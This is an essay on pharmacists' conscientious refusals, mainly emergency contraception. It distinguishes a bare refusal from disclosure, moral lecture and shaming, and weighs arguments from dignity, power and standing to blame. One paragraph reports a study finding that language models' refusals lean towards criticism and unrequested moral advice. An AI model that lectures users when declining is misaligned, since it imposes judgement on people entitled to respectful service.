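# Moral lectures when declining a request: pharmacists, doctors and AI assistants

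## Sorting what a refusing provider says, from a bare no to a moral lecture

Conscientious objection in health care means declining to provide a lawful, professionally accepted service because providing it would violate one's moral or religious beliefs. The idea comes from military service and entered medicine on a large scale with legal abortion. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 excused staff who objected, except when a pregnant woman needed treatment to save her life or prevent lasting harm to her health. The US Congress passed its first "conscience clause" for health workers in 1973, the year of *Roe v. Wade*. In *Conscientious Objection in Medicine*, the bioethicist Mark Wicclair describes how conscientious objection later spread to contraception, fertility treatment, sedation of the dying and assisted death.

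Wicclair defines a conscientious refusal by the reason behind it. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a prescription because the dose is ten times too high is exercising clinical judgement, while one who refuses because they believe supplying the drug would be morally wrong is objecting conscientiously. That belief need not be religious. Wicclair also distinguishes objectors, who want to avoid doing wrong themselves, from obstructors, who want to stop somebody else from acting.

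### Emergency contraception and the step-aside compromise

Pharmacists came into this dispute mainly through emergency contraception, the "morning-after pill", which a woman takes after sex to prevent pregnancy. Kelleher (2010), in *Emergency Contraception and Conscientious Objection*, gives the usual estimate of its benefit: of 100 women who have unprotected sex once in the middle weeks of their cycle, about 8 would become pregnant without the pill and 1 or 2 with it. The pill works less well the later it is taken. Cantor and Baum (2004), in *The Limits of Conscientious Objection*, put the best window for Plan B, the American brand, at 12 to 24 hours. US regulators had just declined to let shops sell it without a prescription, so in most states a woman had to find a doctor and then a pharmacist before she could take it. If the pharmacist refused, the added delay could mean the pill no longer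 worked.

Many refusers also believed that the pill causes abortion. The sociologist Elizabeth Chiarello, writing in The Conversation's *Conflict at the drugstore* (2025), traces some of the confusion to the label. In 1999 it listed the expulsion of a fertilized egg as one way the drug might work; only in 2022 did the Food and Drug Administration relabel Plan B as acting before fertilization. (Medically, both would count as contraception.)

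Pharmacies in England held more than 300,000 consultations on emergency contraception between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Marshall (2026) in *More than 1 million contraception appointments delivered by pharmacies in six months*. Disputes over refusals have also reached other medicines. In August 2025, two pharmacists sued the Walgreens chain and Minnesota's pharmacy board, alleging that they were punished for refusing to dispense gender-affirming drugs. In Britain, a temporary pharmacist was suspended for six months for a similar refusal, as Ryder reports in *Locum suspended for refusing to dispense to trans woman patient*.

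Most professional bodies let pharmacists step aside as long as the patient still gets the medicine. The American Pharmacists Association adopted a version of this policy in 1998. Its witness before a committee of the US House of Representatives, Linda Garrelts MacLean (2005), in *Freedom of Conscience for Small Pharmacies*, summed it up as "stepping away" without "stepping in the way". This requires planning ahead. A second pharmacist works the same shift, the objector transfers the prescription to another pharmacy, or someone who objects to contraception avoids a job in a family-planning clinic.

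The philosopher Dan Brock called this arrangement the "conventional compromise" in *Conscientious refusal by physicians and pharmacists* (2008). An article from Harvard Medical School lists his three conditions: the professional tells the patient about the option, refers the patient to a willing colleague, and does so without imposing an unreasonable burden.

Both sides object to the compromise. Karen Brauer, a past president of Pharmacists for Life, compared referral to declining to kill someone while recommending a man down the street who will. Kelleher thinks the compromise gives the refuser too much, and argues that the law should require every pharmacist, urban or rural, to dispense emergency contraception. For now, we can accept the compromise and suppose that it works perfectly.

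### What the compromise leaves open

Brock's conditions concern only whether the patient gets the medicine, so they leave open what the pharmacist may say in the meantime. People who agree about access disagree sharply about speech. According to Harvard Medical School's account of Brock's position, a pharmacist who informs and refers may also recommend against the product and explain why she thinks it immoral. MacLean gave Congress nearly the opposite advice, saying that pharmacists should not berate patients or even share their personal beliefs, and that with good planning the patient never notices that a pharmacist has declined.

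The transcript of that hearing, the House Committee on Small Business' *Freedom of Conscience for Small Pharmacies* (2005), shows that lawmakers' advisers had noticed the gap too. An aide to the governor of Illinois defended a new state rule as getting women their prescriptions "without hassle, without lecture and without delay", listing the lecture as a separate complaint from the delay.

If words can wrong a patient who gets the medicine ten minutes later, the wrong must be something other than lost treatment. The main candidate is dignitary harm, the harm of treating someone as morally inferior, which can occur even when the person loses no service. The question of whether words alone can wrong someone also arises for AI assistants, which may add disapproval when they decline a request, even if the user can easily find the answer elsewhere. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of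 how language models word their refusals, found that the models lean heavily towards criticism and advice on how to behave, with very little of the softening that people use when they say no.

Reported incidents at pharmacies rarely show how much a pharmacist's words upset a patient, because the patient was also denied the drug. Cantor and Baum recount a 2004 case in New Hampshire in which a pharmacist refused a 21-year-old single mother, would not direct her elsewhere, and berated her. She pulled over in the parking lot and cried. Nobody can tell from this account how much of her distress came from the berating and how much from leaving without the pill.

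The case of Megan Kelly, an Illinois teacher who testified at the 2005 hearing, presents the reverse difficulty. Her pharmacist cited "personal beliefs" and told her to go elsewhere. Nothing in her account amounts to a lecture, yet she described the experience as humiliating. She too left without her medicine. Isolating the effect of the words means holding everything else constant, which requires an invented case.

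### Six refusals at one counter

A woman hands a pharmacist a prescription for emergency contraception at six in the evening. The pharmacist objects to contraception itself, but a colleague in the back room does not and will be free in ten minutes. The versions of this case differ only in what the pharmacist says first. In each one, the pharmacist speaks quietly, with no other customer within earshot, and ends with "My colleague will fill it for you in about ten minutes," which the colleague then does.

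| Version | What the pharmacist says first |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I won't be filling this one." |
| Disclosure | "I have a moral objection to supplying this, so I don't fill it." |
| Disclosure with a reason | "My faith teaches that sex should stay open to the chance of a child, so I don't supply contraception." |
| Moral judgement | "What you're asking for is wrong." |
| Moral lecture | "What you're asking for is wrong. A child is a gift, and you're treating one as a mess to clean up. Go home, think about how you want to live, and don't take this pill." |
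| Shaming | "You ought to be ashamed of yourself. A decent woman would never need this." |

In a bare refusal, the provider gives no reason. The woman learns that this pharmacist won't help and that someone else will. She may assume the problem is stock or insurance, or she may guess the real reason. The complaint that led to the Illinois rule concerned a pharmacist who said "I don't fill those" and told the caller to try again several hours later, when a different pharmacist would be on duty.

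Other neutral-sounding phrases can mislead. "We're out of stock" would be a lie if the pharmacy had the drug. Luke Vander Bleek, who owned four Illinois pharmacies, told the committee that his policy was to cite "company policy" quietly and confidentially, and to mention human life only if the patient asked why. That is technically accurate, but Vander Bleek set the policy himself, and a patient could easily mistake a moral objection for a commercial decision.

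Disclosure adds one fact, that the refusal rests on the provider's own moral objection, and passes no judgement on the patient. In Wisconsin in 2002, the pharmacist Neil Noesen asked a student whether she meant to use her pills for contraception, then told her that filling the prescription would be against his religious beliefs. She thought he was kidding, as McLean relates in *Conscientious Refusal*. In the Hastings Center's *Conscience Clauses, Health Care Providers, and Parents*, Nancy Berlinger supports this candour, arguing that professionals must not conceal a personal commitment that affects other people's rights and lives. Her view is hard to reconcile with MacLean's ideal of a patient who never finds out.

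Once the pharmacist gives his reason, the woman can work out what he probably thinks of her. Wicclair quotes the philosopher Michael Bayles's point about abortion that a doctor who thinks the operation immoral is committed to thinking that both the patient who has it and the colleague who performs it do wrong. Similarly, a principle about sex and children applies to the customer as well as the pharmacist. Moral judgement means saying *or implying* that the request, or the person making it, is wrong, so the pharmacist can judge the customer in giving his reason, even if he never says "you". With "My faith teaches" or "I don't supply", he limits the claim to his own conduct, but "Contraception is an offence against life" covers hers too.

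A provider who only discloses a moral objection doesn't seem to be telling the person asking that she is doing wrong, even if she can infer that the provider thinks so, since nobody has moral objections to handing over something they think harmless. When a vegetarian guest declines the roast, the hosts know the guest has views about eating meat, but they don't usually hear the refusal as a verdict on themselves.

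A pharmacist who passes moral judgement is commenting on the patient's request rather than on their own position. The judgement tells the patient nothing more about how to get the medicine or how to take it.

A moral lecture is unrequested moral judgement developed into argument, admonition or advice to change course. The pharmacist now wants something from the woman, and in Wicclair's vocabulary his speech has become "outer-directed", although he isn't blocking the prescription, which is already on its way to his colleague. If she asks what he has against the pill, he can answer at some length without lecturing her, because she asked. Adam Sonfield observed in *Rights vs. Responsibilities* (2005) that much of the public debate had centred on pharmacists who refused to transfer prescriptions or tried, often with hostility, to talk women out of using the drug.

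Shaming is speech that aims to make the person feel morally lesser, or predictably does so. In the table's example, the pharmacist talks about the person's character instead of her request. The example is shorter than the lecture and contains no argument, so the six versions are not ordered by length, and they are only roughly ordered by severity.

Shaming can also overlap with the other kinds, because its definition covers predictable effects as well as aims. The lecture would shame if delivered across a full waiting room, whatever the provider intended, and the bare refusal might too if it came with a look of disgust. Kelly's pharmacist was shaming her only if an ordinary pharmacist could have foreseen that those words would humiliate her, and the testimony of one woman who also went home without her prescription can't establish that.

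### Clinical counselling and false information

Pharmacists have to tell patients many unwelcome things that are not moral speech. Clinical counselling covers risks, interactions, timing and correct use. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist's Integral Role in Providing Emergency Contraceptive Counseling* says pharmacists should advise women to take Plan B One-Step, the single-tablet version, as soon as possible within 72 hours and not to rely on it as routine birth control. Sometimes the right advice is not to take a drug at all, and MacLean gives the examples of amoxicillin for someone allergic to penicillin and an oral contraceptive for someone with a history of blood clots. In all six versions, the woman at the counter should get whatever counselling she needs, from either the objector or the colleague.

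The same sentence can belong to either category. "This isn't meant for regular use" is standard advice, but said with a raised eyebrow it is a comment on the patient's sex life. Noesen's question about the purpose of the prescription could have been clinical, since doctors also prescribe contraceptives for acne and migraine, but he used the answer to decide whether his religion allowed him to fill it. A fair test is whether any medical fact would make the pharmacist withdraw the remark. A pharmacist would drop a warning about penicillin on learning that the patient has no allergy, but nothing in her medical record would change a moral objection to contraception. The Pennsylvania Code makes a similar distinction, advising objectors against "nonhealth related judgmental or confrontational activities".

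False information is a separate fault. "This pill causes an abortion" is an incorrect factual claim about a drug. A pharmacist who approved of the pill and said the same thing kindly would mislead the woman just as badly, and she might act on it. Pharmacists can also make such errors in good faith. Cantor and Baum cite a survey in which a majority of pharmacists wrongly agreed that repeated use of emergency contraception is medically risky. In 2005 the Plan B label gave some support to the warning that the drug might act after fertilization, but it has given none since 2022.

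"Life deserves protection from the moment of fertilization", on the other hand, is a moral claim, so changing the label cannot refute it. The invented pharmacist objects instead to contraception itself, and his objection doesn't depend on the label either. His lecture contains no false statement about how the pill works, and it delays nobody, so if it wrongs the woman at the counter, it must do so for some reason other than misinformation or lost time.

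## Testing whether a lecture wrongs a patient who still gets the medicine

Suppose the woman at the counter takes her pill fifteen minutes after the lecture. Anyone who thinks the pharmacist still wronged her has to name something he did to her that he would have avoided by handing over the pill without a lecture. There are five main possibilities: he may have injured her dignity, damaged her self-image, exploited his power over her, blamed her when he had no right to, or made her less likely to seek help next time.

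We can test each argument by applying it to the bare refusal, the disclosure and the lecture. If an argument counts as heavily against the bare refusal as against the lecture, it is an argument against conscientious objection itself, and people who accept the step-aside compromise can't use it to condemn only the lecture.

Harming someone is also different from wronging them. The philosopher Carolyn McLeod draws this distinction in *Harm or Mere Inconvenience?* (2010), using Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake. A shopkeeper suffers harm when a rival opens across the street and takes all his customers, but the rival hasn't wronged him. A trespasser who improves somebody's land wrongs the owner without, on balance, harming him. So a pharmacist's lecture may upset a patient without wronging her, or wrong her even if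 she isn't upset.

### What humiliated Nicole Arteaga

In June 2018 Nicole Arteaga of Peoria, Arizona, was nine weeks pregnant when her doctor found that the pregnancy had stopped developing and that she would miscarry. She chose medication over surgery and went to a Walgreens pharmacy with her seven-year-old. The pharmacist refused to give her misoprostol, a drug that can complete a miscarriage or end a pregnancy. Mic's *Woman denied miscarriage medicine by Walgreens says pharmacist was making that choice for me* quotes her online review, in which she wrote that he was "perfectly fine" handing over the painkillers.

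The reports contain very little of what the pharmacist said. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona allows pharmacists to refuse to fill prescriptions based on beliefs*, Arteaga recalled, "He said it was his ethics," and added that at first she thought he wasn't serious. In ABC13's *Arizona woman says Walgreens pharmacist denied her prescription to end pregnancy* (2018), she described his manner as "pretty much like, no, I'm not giving it to you". *Arizona Woman Denied (Legal) Abortion Medication by Walgreens Pharmacist* (Goldfine, 2018) reports that he had first asked whether she was pregnant. That question could have been clinical, since doctors also prescribe misoprostol to prevent stomach ulcers, and ulcer patients shouldn't take it during pregnancy. In these accounts, he curtly gives his ethics as the reason for refusing, but he doesn't call her request wrong, argue with her or urge her to reconsider.

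She nevertheless left "in tears, ashamed and feeling humiliated", she wrote in a Facebook post that *How a Walgreens Pharmacist (Legally) Refused to Give This Woman a Doctor-Prescribed Abortion Pill* (Drell, 2018) reprints in full. She had explained her miscarriage to the pharmacist in front of her child and the five customers standing behind her, and he still said no.

Accounts differ on how much he did to help. Arteaga told Drell that he suggested trying elsewhere in town or coming back the next day, though he doubted the other pharmacist would fill the prescription either. Walgreens told the Associated Press, in *Pharmacist Denies Woman Miscarriage Drug On Moral Grounds* (2018), that he was the only pharmacist on duty and had called another branch. Both accounts may be true. She later received an email saying the prescription was ready across town, according to NPR's *Walgreens Pharmacist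 Refuses To Provide Drug For Ariz. Woman With Unviable Pregnancy*. She got the drug there, though she hadn't known at the counter that she would.

Much of her humiliation therefore came from the refusal and its setting. "All I could feel was helplessness," she told CNN. If a willing colleague had been in the back room and nobody had been in the queue, she would have been spared most of the helplessness and all of the exposure. She would still have learned, two days after losing a pregnancy she wanted, that a stranger thought her treatment unethical. We can't tell from her account how much of the shame came from that. But it shows that a patient can feel humiliated without hearing a lecture, and a rule against lectures would not have changed what happened to her that evening.

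### Treating the patient as a moral inferior

The legal debate about dignitary harm owes much to *Conscience Wars* (2015), by the law professors Douglas NeJaime and Reva Siegel. It deals with people who seek exemptions from the law because they don't want to be complicit in someone else's sin, such as employers who won't insure contraception and bakers who won't make a cake for a same-sex wedding. NeJaime and Siegel contrast them with a Muslim prisoner who wanted to keep his beard against prison rules. The prisoner was asking to follow his own religion and condemned nobody, whereas the employers' claim rests on the view that their employees are sinning.

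In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court reasoned that exempting such an employer need have "precisely zero" effect on the women who worked there, because the government had other ways of getting them contraception. That is the reasoning of the step-aside compromise, applied to a whole country. NeJaime and Siegel think it overlooks a kind of harm. Besides material harms, such as losing access to a service, they count dignitary harms, by which they mean the social meaning of an exemption, including stigma. Their argument can be adapted to the counter like this:

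1. A person who asks a licensed professional for a lawful service is entitled to treatment as a moral equal.
2. A pharmacist who refuses because he thinks she is sinning marks her as a lesser person, especially where a large movement repeats the same condemnation.
3. Getting the medicine from his colleague doesn't remove the mark.
4. So he wrongs her even though she gets the medicine.

A patient who is refused without explanation gets no such message if she assumes the drug is out of stock, although the law that lets him refuse still has a public meaning. A disclosure does send that message, at least if she draws the obvious inference. So the argument applies to much more than lectures, as its authors intend. Their post on the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling, *Obergefell on Conscience* (2015), argues that concern about such harm should guide whether the law accommodates religious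 objectors at all, as well as how.

A Minnesota appeals court took a similar view of refusals. Andrea Anderson's contraception failed in 2019, and a pharmacist in the small town of McGregor would not fill her prescription for ella, another emergency contraceptive. She made a round trip of about 100 miles to get it elsewhere. In a deposition she spoke of "embarrassment and shame", according to MPR News' *Jury finds MN pharmacist did not discriminate in denying emergency contraception* (2022). The jury put her emotional harm at $25,000 but found no discrimination, so she couldn't collect. The appeals court then ruled that the refusal was sex discrimination. It also held, according to Courthouse News, that she did not need to show a "material disadvantage" to win. Because she had to make that trip, Anderson did lose access in the sense used here, but on the court's reading of the law she could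 have won even if she hadn't.

To apply to lectures alone, the argument would have to show that telling someone she is doing wrong treats her as an inferior. Often it doesn't. Friends criticize each other, and a person who argues with you assumes that you can follow an argument. An equal can say "What you're asking for is wrong," but saying "A decent woman would never need this" ranks the patient below other women.

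The invented lecture is closer to that second remark than it first appears. When the pharmacist tells the woman that she is treating a child "as a mess to clean up", he accuses her of contempt without evidence. Dignitary harm is a good reason to condemn that sentence and a better reason to condemn the shaming version, but it is a weaker reason to condemn a respectful lecture that sticks to the ethics of contraception.

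### A patient's idea of herself

McLeod starts from the stigma that already surrounds emergency contraception. Studies she cites found that young women in particular worried about being seen as "that kind of woman" when they asked for it, promiscuous or careless. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many women who ask for emergency contraception already feel this stigma.
2. When a respected professional refuses on moral grounds, he can bring the stigma to the woman's mind, whatever he intends.
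3. That can set back her ability to go on seeking the drug, her hold on her idea of herself as a responsible person, or her sense of security in a society that respects her control over her own body.
4. Setbacks to interests as important as these are harms.
5. So refusals harm many women, including those who could easily get the drug nearby.

McLeod sets browbeating and moral persuasion aside because, she explains, nobody knows how common they are, and because she wants to show that even a simple refusal causes harm. She is answering the philosophers Elizabeth Fenton and Loren Lomasky, who argued in *Dispensing with Liberty* (2005) that a woman with another pharmacy close by is only inconvenienced.

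The argument therefore counts against a disclosure, and against a bare refusal too if the woman guesses the reason. McLeod also considers a pharmacist who tries to soften his refusal by saying that he is worried about the embryo and has no view on the woman's sex life. She thinks he may only replace one insult with another, because his explanation implies that good women are maternal and don't put their offspring at risk. If she is right, a pharmacist can do more damage with each sentence he adds, so a lecture can do more than a short explanation.

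Her evidence is weaker than her reasoning. The studies she cites are about the stigma of asking for the drug, and she presents her claim about moral identity as a conjecture, supported by individual women's reports. She also leaves open whether the harm is a wrong, and doubts that refusals would cause the harm in a society that didn't oppress women.

An imagined case can test that last doubt. A pharmacist tells a man buying condoms that he ought to be thinking about marriage. The man faces no comparable stereotype, and the lecture doesn't harm how he sees himself, but the pharmacist has still overstepped. So at least part of what is wrong with a lecture must come from something other than the stigma attached to women's sexuality.

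McLeod's later book, *Conscience in Reproductive Health Care* (2020), adds an argument from loyalty. She argues that professionals who control access to a service are fiduciaries, meaning that, like trustees, they hold their power on condition that they use it for someone else's benefit. They should therefore put the patient's interest in getting care before their own interest in acting on conscience. This argument would rule out many refusals that the compromise allows, so it can't single out the lecture either.

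The part of the argument that concerns trust still applies under the compromise, though. A patient usually has to take a pharmacist's word about doses and side effects. If he has just urged her not to take the pill, she has reason to wonder whether his warning about nausea is medical advice or another attempt to dissuade her. Simply disclosing that he objects creates less of this problem and may even help, since she then knows which of his remarks to discount.

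### Lecturing someone who cannot easily leave

Arteaga told FOX 10 Phoenix that the pharmacist's power over her had left her feeling there was nothing she could do. The argument from unequal power turns on what a pharmacist may do with such a hold over a patient:

1. The patient needs a drug that she can get only through a licensed professional, and she is short of time.
2. A person who controls something another person urgently needs should not use that control to make her listen to moral views she hasn't asked for.
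3. A pharmacist who lectures a patient before arranging her prescription does exactly that.
4. So he wrongs her, even if he then arranges it.

Despite Fenton and Lomasky's libertarian leanings, their argument supports the first premise. McLeod reports that they think pharmacists and their clients do not meet as moral equals, because licensing shields pharmacists from competition and prevents clients from buying their drugs wherever they like. They use this to argue that some pharmacists, such as those in rural areas, should have to dispense. This inequality is also a reason for pharmacists to show restraint in what they say to clients, since the law requires those clients to go through a pharmacist.

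A pharmacist who refuses without giving a reason doesn't use his power over the patient to make her listen to anything. If he discloses his reason, she hears one sentence, which at least tells her why someone else will be serving her. The argument therefore counts against lecturing but not against stepping aside.

Hester, Schonfeld and Amoura take the same concern further in *Gatekeeping and Personal Values*. They argue that emergency contraception is safer than many drugs sold over the counter, so a professional who withholds it is already misusing the role of gatekeeper. They do allow professionals to act as advisers. But a pharmacist holds his position because he knows about drugs, and he isn't using that knowledge when he tells a patient that "a child is a gift", even if he calls it advice.

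The order of his sentences matters too. In the invented case the pharmacist mentions his colleague last, so during the lecture the woman doesn't know whether she will get the pill, and she has good reason to stand there, keep quiet and look receptive. If he first said "My colleague will fill it for you in about ten minutes", she could walk away and wait elsewhere in the shop. That would remove much of the pressure, although she would still have to spend ten minutes in his shop and might need to come back next month.

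The pressure would also ease if she could pick the pill off a shelf herself. In 2019 the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists recommended that Britain either allow this or make the pill free, according to *Refusing to supply emergency hormonal contraception undermines our profession*, an opinion piece in The Pharmaceutical Journal.

Being overheard makes the inequality worse. Many real counters, unlike the invented one, have a queue. Bystanders learn almost nothing if the pharmacist says "I won't be filling this one." If the pharmacist says "I have a moral objection to supplying this" at normal volume, they learn that the customer wants something controversial, so even disclosure can expose her. Bystanders who overhear a lecture learn roughly what she wants and what a professional thinks of her for wanting it.

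Arteaga disclosed her most private information while trying to explain herself to the man refusing her. A moral refusal encourages patients to defend themselves like this even when the refuser hasn't asked them to. Taking the patient to a consulting room would keep what she discloses private, but the closed door would make it harder for her to leave during a lecture.

### Blame from a stranger

So far, the case against the pharmacist has depended little on whether his moral view is correct. Standing to blame is likewise a separate matter from whether an act is wrong: to have it is to be entitled to blame a given person for a given act. People deny that someone has standing when they ask "Who are you to talk?" or say "Mind your own business." Philosophers commonly say that hypocrites lack standing, as do people who took part in the wrong and meddlers, who blame people for wrongs that are none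 of their business. Linda Radzik's *On Minding Your Own Business* (2011) examines the everyday thought behind the complaint about meddling, that some wrongs are not for just anyone to raise with the wrongdoer.

Applied to the counter, the argument has three steps:

1. A person may blame someone to her face for a private choice only if the choice is in some way his business.
2. Whether a customer uses contraception is not the business of a pharmacist who has stepped aside from supplying it.
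3. So he should not blame her for it, even if contraception is wrong.

The woman's sister could give her the same lecture. The woman might be furious, but she couldn't very well say that her life was no concern of her sister's, as she could to a pharmacist who has known her for half a minute.

A bare refusal passes this test because the pharmacist blames nobody. Disclosure also passes, since he speaks only about his own conduct. The lecture fails, and so does the single sentence "What you're asking for is wrong." This is the easiest of the five arguments for the pharmacist to accept, because he can keep all his beliefs about contraception and still conclude that he isn't the person to raise them with the patient.

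The pharmacist could say that the patient made it his business by asking him to take part. That's true up to a point, and it entitles him to decide whether to take part. But once he has declined and a colleague has taken over, he has no further part to decide about. Besides, if he passes the prescription to his colleague, he is helping the patient get the thing he condemns, which is why some objectors refuse to refer patients. An objector who does refer a patient, and then scolds her for going through with it, could be accused of blaming her for something he helped her do.

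A pharmacist who believes that the pill can kill an embryo has a better answer to the complaint that he is meddling. He can say that a threat to a third party's life is everybody's business, just as an assault in the street is the business of any passer-by. That makes the complaint much weaker, so the case against his lecture has to rest more on his power over the patient and on how little he knows about her. The invented pharmacist can't give this answer, because he objects to contraception itself.

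A pharmacist usually knows little about the patient beyond the drug and dose on her prescription. He can't tell whether a condom broke, whether someone raped her, or whether another pregnancy would endanger her life. Arteaga complained that the man who refused her "knows nothing of my struggles". If he had also lectured her about protecting unborn life, he would have been talking to a woman whose pregnancy had already failed. Ignorance is a different fault from meddling, and he could learn more by asking questions, but the questions would be intrusive.

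Some philosophers doubt that standing matters at all. Macalester Bell, in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013), argues that criticism can be apt and valuable even when it comes from someone who supposedly has no standing to offer it. She has a point about the listener, since the woman shouldn't dismiss a true criticism merely because it came from the pharmacist. But a patient may have reason to consider a criticism that the pharmacist had no good reason to force on her. The importance of standing is hardest to dispute when the critic has a job to do for the person he is criticizing and the criticism is not part of that job.

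### The next visit

The argument from deterrence concerns the patient's future care. If a pharmacist's words make a woman less likely to ask for timely care again, and he could have foreseen this and didn't need to say them, then he did something wrong even though she got the pill today.

Some evidence supports taking the effect seriously. In one interview study that McLeod cites, some women found it easier not to think about the risk of pregnancy than to face the stigma of asking for the drug. The Royal College's 2019 report found that pharmacists were generally non-judgemental, yet many women left the consultation "feeling uncomfortable, embarrassed or judged", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. But neither finding compares women who were lectured with women who were politely refused. Embarrassment evidently puts people off even when nobody refuses them, so the extra effect of a lecture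 is plausible but unmeasured.

A bare refusal, or news of one, can also deter people. Arteaga's post was shared more than 30,000 times, and any reader who decided to avoid pharmacies because of it did so without hearing of a lecture. Deterrence therefore counts against all three versions, probably more strongly against each than the one before. It is also an odd basis for a complaint by the woman in the invented case, because she has her medicine and deterrence mainly concerns her future self and other women.

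The lecturer differs from the other refusers in that he *wants* to deter her, as "Don't take this pill" makes clear. Wanting to change someone's mind is not wrong in itself. If she thinks over what he said about children and decides she agrees, she has made her own choice. But if she walks out because she can't bear to stand there for another ten minutes, he has kept her from acting on her choice without changing her mind. He can't know in advance which will happen, and there is a serious risk that an embarrassed patient who is short of time will walk out.

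### What someone who accepts stepping aside can say

The table shows how far each argument reaches when the patient gets her medicine in ten minutes.

| Argument | Bare refusal | Disclosure | Moral lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignitary harm | Only through the public meaning of letting him refuse | Yes, where the stigma is strong | Yes, above all when he demeans her |
| Moral identity and security | Only if she guesses the reason | Yes | Yes, and more severely |
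| Loyalty to the patient | Yes | Yes | Yes, with added damage to trust |
| Unequal power | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Standing to blame | No | No | Yes |
| Deterrence | Possibly | Possibly | Probably more, but unmeasured |

People who think pharmacists may step aside can consistently use the arguments from unequal power and from standing to blame. They can also make limited use of the other arguments. They could grant that a polite refusal does some harm to the patient's dignity or self-image, but say that society accepts this harm to protect the pharmacist's moral integrity. The additional harm of a lecture would then need its own justification, and the pharmacist could give one only by showing that his conscience requires him to lecture as well as refuse.

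People who reject the compromise don't need to separate the lecture from the refusal, because they think the refusal is already a wrong and a lecture makes it worse.

### Two defences of the lecture

A defender of the lecturing pharmacist might say that the lecture adds nothing, because the patient already knows what he thinks of her request once he has politely declined on moral grounds.

This is partly right about feelings. Arteaga heard hardly more than the word "ethics" and went home ashamed. But people distinguish between knowing about a judgement and being told it. Most couples know which relatives disapprove of their marriage, and would still mind if one stood up at the wedding and said so. The lecturer also goes beyond what the patient could infer from a disclosure. He guesses at her motives, tells her how to live and asks her to give up the pill.

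The defence is also risky for anyone who wants to protect conscientious objection. If a polite refusal conveyed everything a lecture conveys, whatever is wrong with the lecture would also be wrong with the refusal, and NeJaime and Siegel's case against broad exemptions would be stronger.

The other defence is that being offended is part of living among people who disagree. Fenton and Lomasky accept that a refused woman "may experience discomfort at being branded a moral transgressor", but deny that this is an "actionable harm". As McLeod explains their view, an adult can or should be able to get past moral disapproval. Girgis (2016), replying to NeJaime and Siegel, goes further and argues that the "dignitary" harm of expressing moral opposition is a feature of a healthy system of civil liberties. In *What Is Conscience and Why Is Respect for It So Important?* (2008), the physician and ethicist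 Daniel Sulmasy defends objectors in the name of tolerance, which he defines as mutual respect for conscience.

These are good reasons not to punish people for voicing unpopular moral views, but they do little to justify a lecture at the counter. Fenton and Lomasky mostly discuss what the law may demand, and many wrongs are legal. They also accept that browbeating could harm the patient, so they draw a line somewhere between disapproval and harassment. The pharmacist can still exercise the liberty that Girgis defends when his shift ends. He can write to the newspaper or march against contraception, and anyone who disagrees can answer him or walk away.

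Sulmasy's definition of tolerance requires *mutual* respect, and the patient has a conscience too. She may have thought hard about whether to take the pill. She shows tolerance by accepting the pharmacist's refusal and waiting for his colleague, and he could show her the same tolerance by letting her act on her own judgement without an argument at the till.

Still, the defenders of free expression are right that offence alone doesn't make a wrong. A pharmacist who upsets a woman with a courteous disclosure may not have wronged her. But someone can also be wronged without taking offence. A woman might find the whole lecture hilarious, think no less of herself and happily use the same pharmacy again. The pharmacist still made her listen to it before telling her that she could have her medicine, and criticised her over something that was none of his business.

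## Testing what conscience entitles a refuser to say

To defend his lecture, the pharmacist needs an argument about speech. Showing that he may step aside isn't enough, because he could have done so without telling the woman how to live. Philosophers, doctors and theologians have offered several arguments he could use. Each might show that he should disclose his objection or explain it if she asks, but to defend the lecture, one of them must show that he may lecture her when she hasn't asked.

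### Integrity and the wish to bear witness

The usual reason for protecting conscientious objection is moral integrity, which means living by one's deepest moral commitments. Wicclair thinks accommodation should give doctors the "moral space" to practise medicine without betraying those commitments. By accommodation he means letting them refuse to offer or provide a service without losing their job or licence or being sued. The pharmacist can keep his hands "morally clean", in Wicclair's phrase, by letting his colleague take over.

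The pharmacist can answer with another part of Wicclair's account. Wicclair recommends considerable deference to an objector's own view of whether referring a patient makes him an accomplice, rather than trying to settle the question, since the aim is to let people practise by their own moral beliefs. Suppose a pharmacist sincerely believes that keeping quiet while a customer sins betrays his faith as seriously as selling her the pill would. It seems arbitrary to defer to him about referral but not about silence.

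But the two requests place different demands on other people. A pharmacist who wants to be excused from dispensing needs a colleague to do the work and the patient to wait. If he wants to tell the patient his moral objection, he needs her to listen, and deferring to his beliefs about his own duties doesn't entitle him to her attention. A duty to reprove would also be hard to limit. It would extend to customers buying condoms, and even to customers buying cough syrup if he knew they were living with a partner outside marriage.

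Wicclair also discusses doctors who feel bound to *provide* something that the law or their hospital prohibits. Some American paediatricians have kept offering gender-affirming care to adolescents in states that ban it. Their integrity is at stake as much as any objector's. If a pharmacist doubts that integrity alone entitles these doctors to act, he can't claim that it entitles him to lecture.

Organizations that speak for objectors ask for a right to abstain. Pharmacists for Life International's *Pharmacists' Model Conscience Clause* (1988) would protect a pharmacist's "refusal to perform any act or the omission of any act". The Catholic Medical Association (2022) supports pharmacists who refuse services that conflict with their conscience or religion. *Conscientious Objection and the Pharmacist*, an article in *Science*, defends the right to "step away" but adds that this doesn't allow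 pharmacists to "impose their personal morals on patients". The two organizations were addressing lawmakers and employers, and may have assumed that free speech already covered anything a pharmacist wanted to say, but a right to refuse doesn't entitle a pharmacist to a patient's attention.

### How much candour requires

In *Conscience and the Way of Medicine* (2019), the physician Farr Curlin and the philosopher Christopher Tollefsen want doctors to be more open about their moral views. They argue that a doctor's commitment is to the patient's health, and they reject the picture of the doctor as a "provider of services" who supplies whatever is legal and wanted. In their view, doctors who disagree with a request should tell the patient frankly what the options are, which ones they will offer and why they recommend one over another, rather than "feign moral neutrality". Curlin and Tollefsen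 also expect open disagreement among doctors to make people think harder about their choices.

That last point gives the pharmacist little support for saying that his lecture does the woman a service, because nearly everything Curlin and Tollefsen want doctors to be frank about concerns the doctor's own conduct. Their account of conscience is even narrower. Conscience, they write, "judges a person's own actions or motives, not those of others". They use this to answer critics who complain that a refusing doctor lets his conscience override the patient's. A pharmacist who relies on that answer can report his conscience's judgement about dispensing. "What you're asking for is wrong" may be his sincere moral belief, but it isn't a judgement of conscience in their sense.

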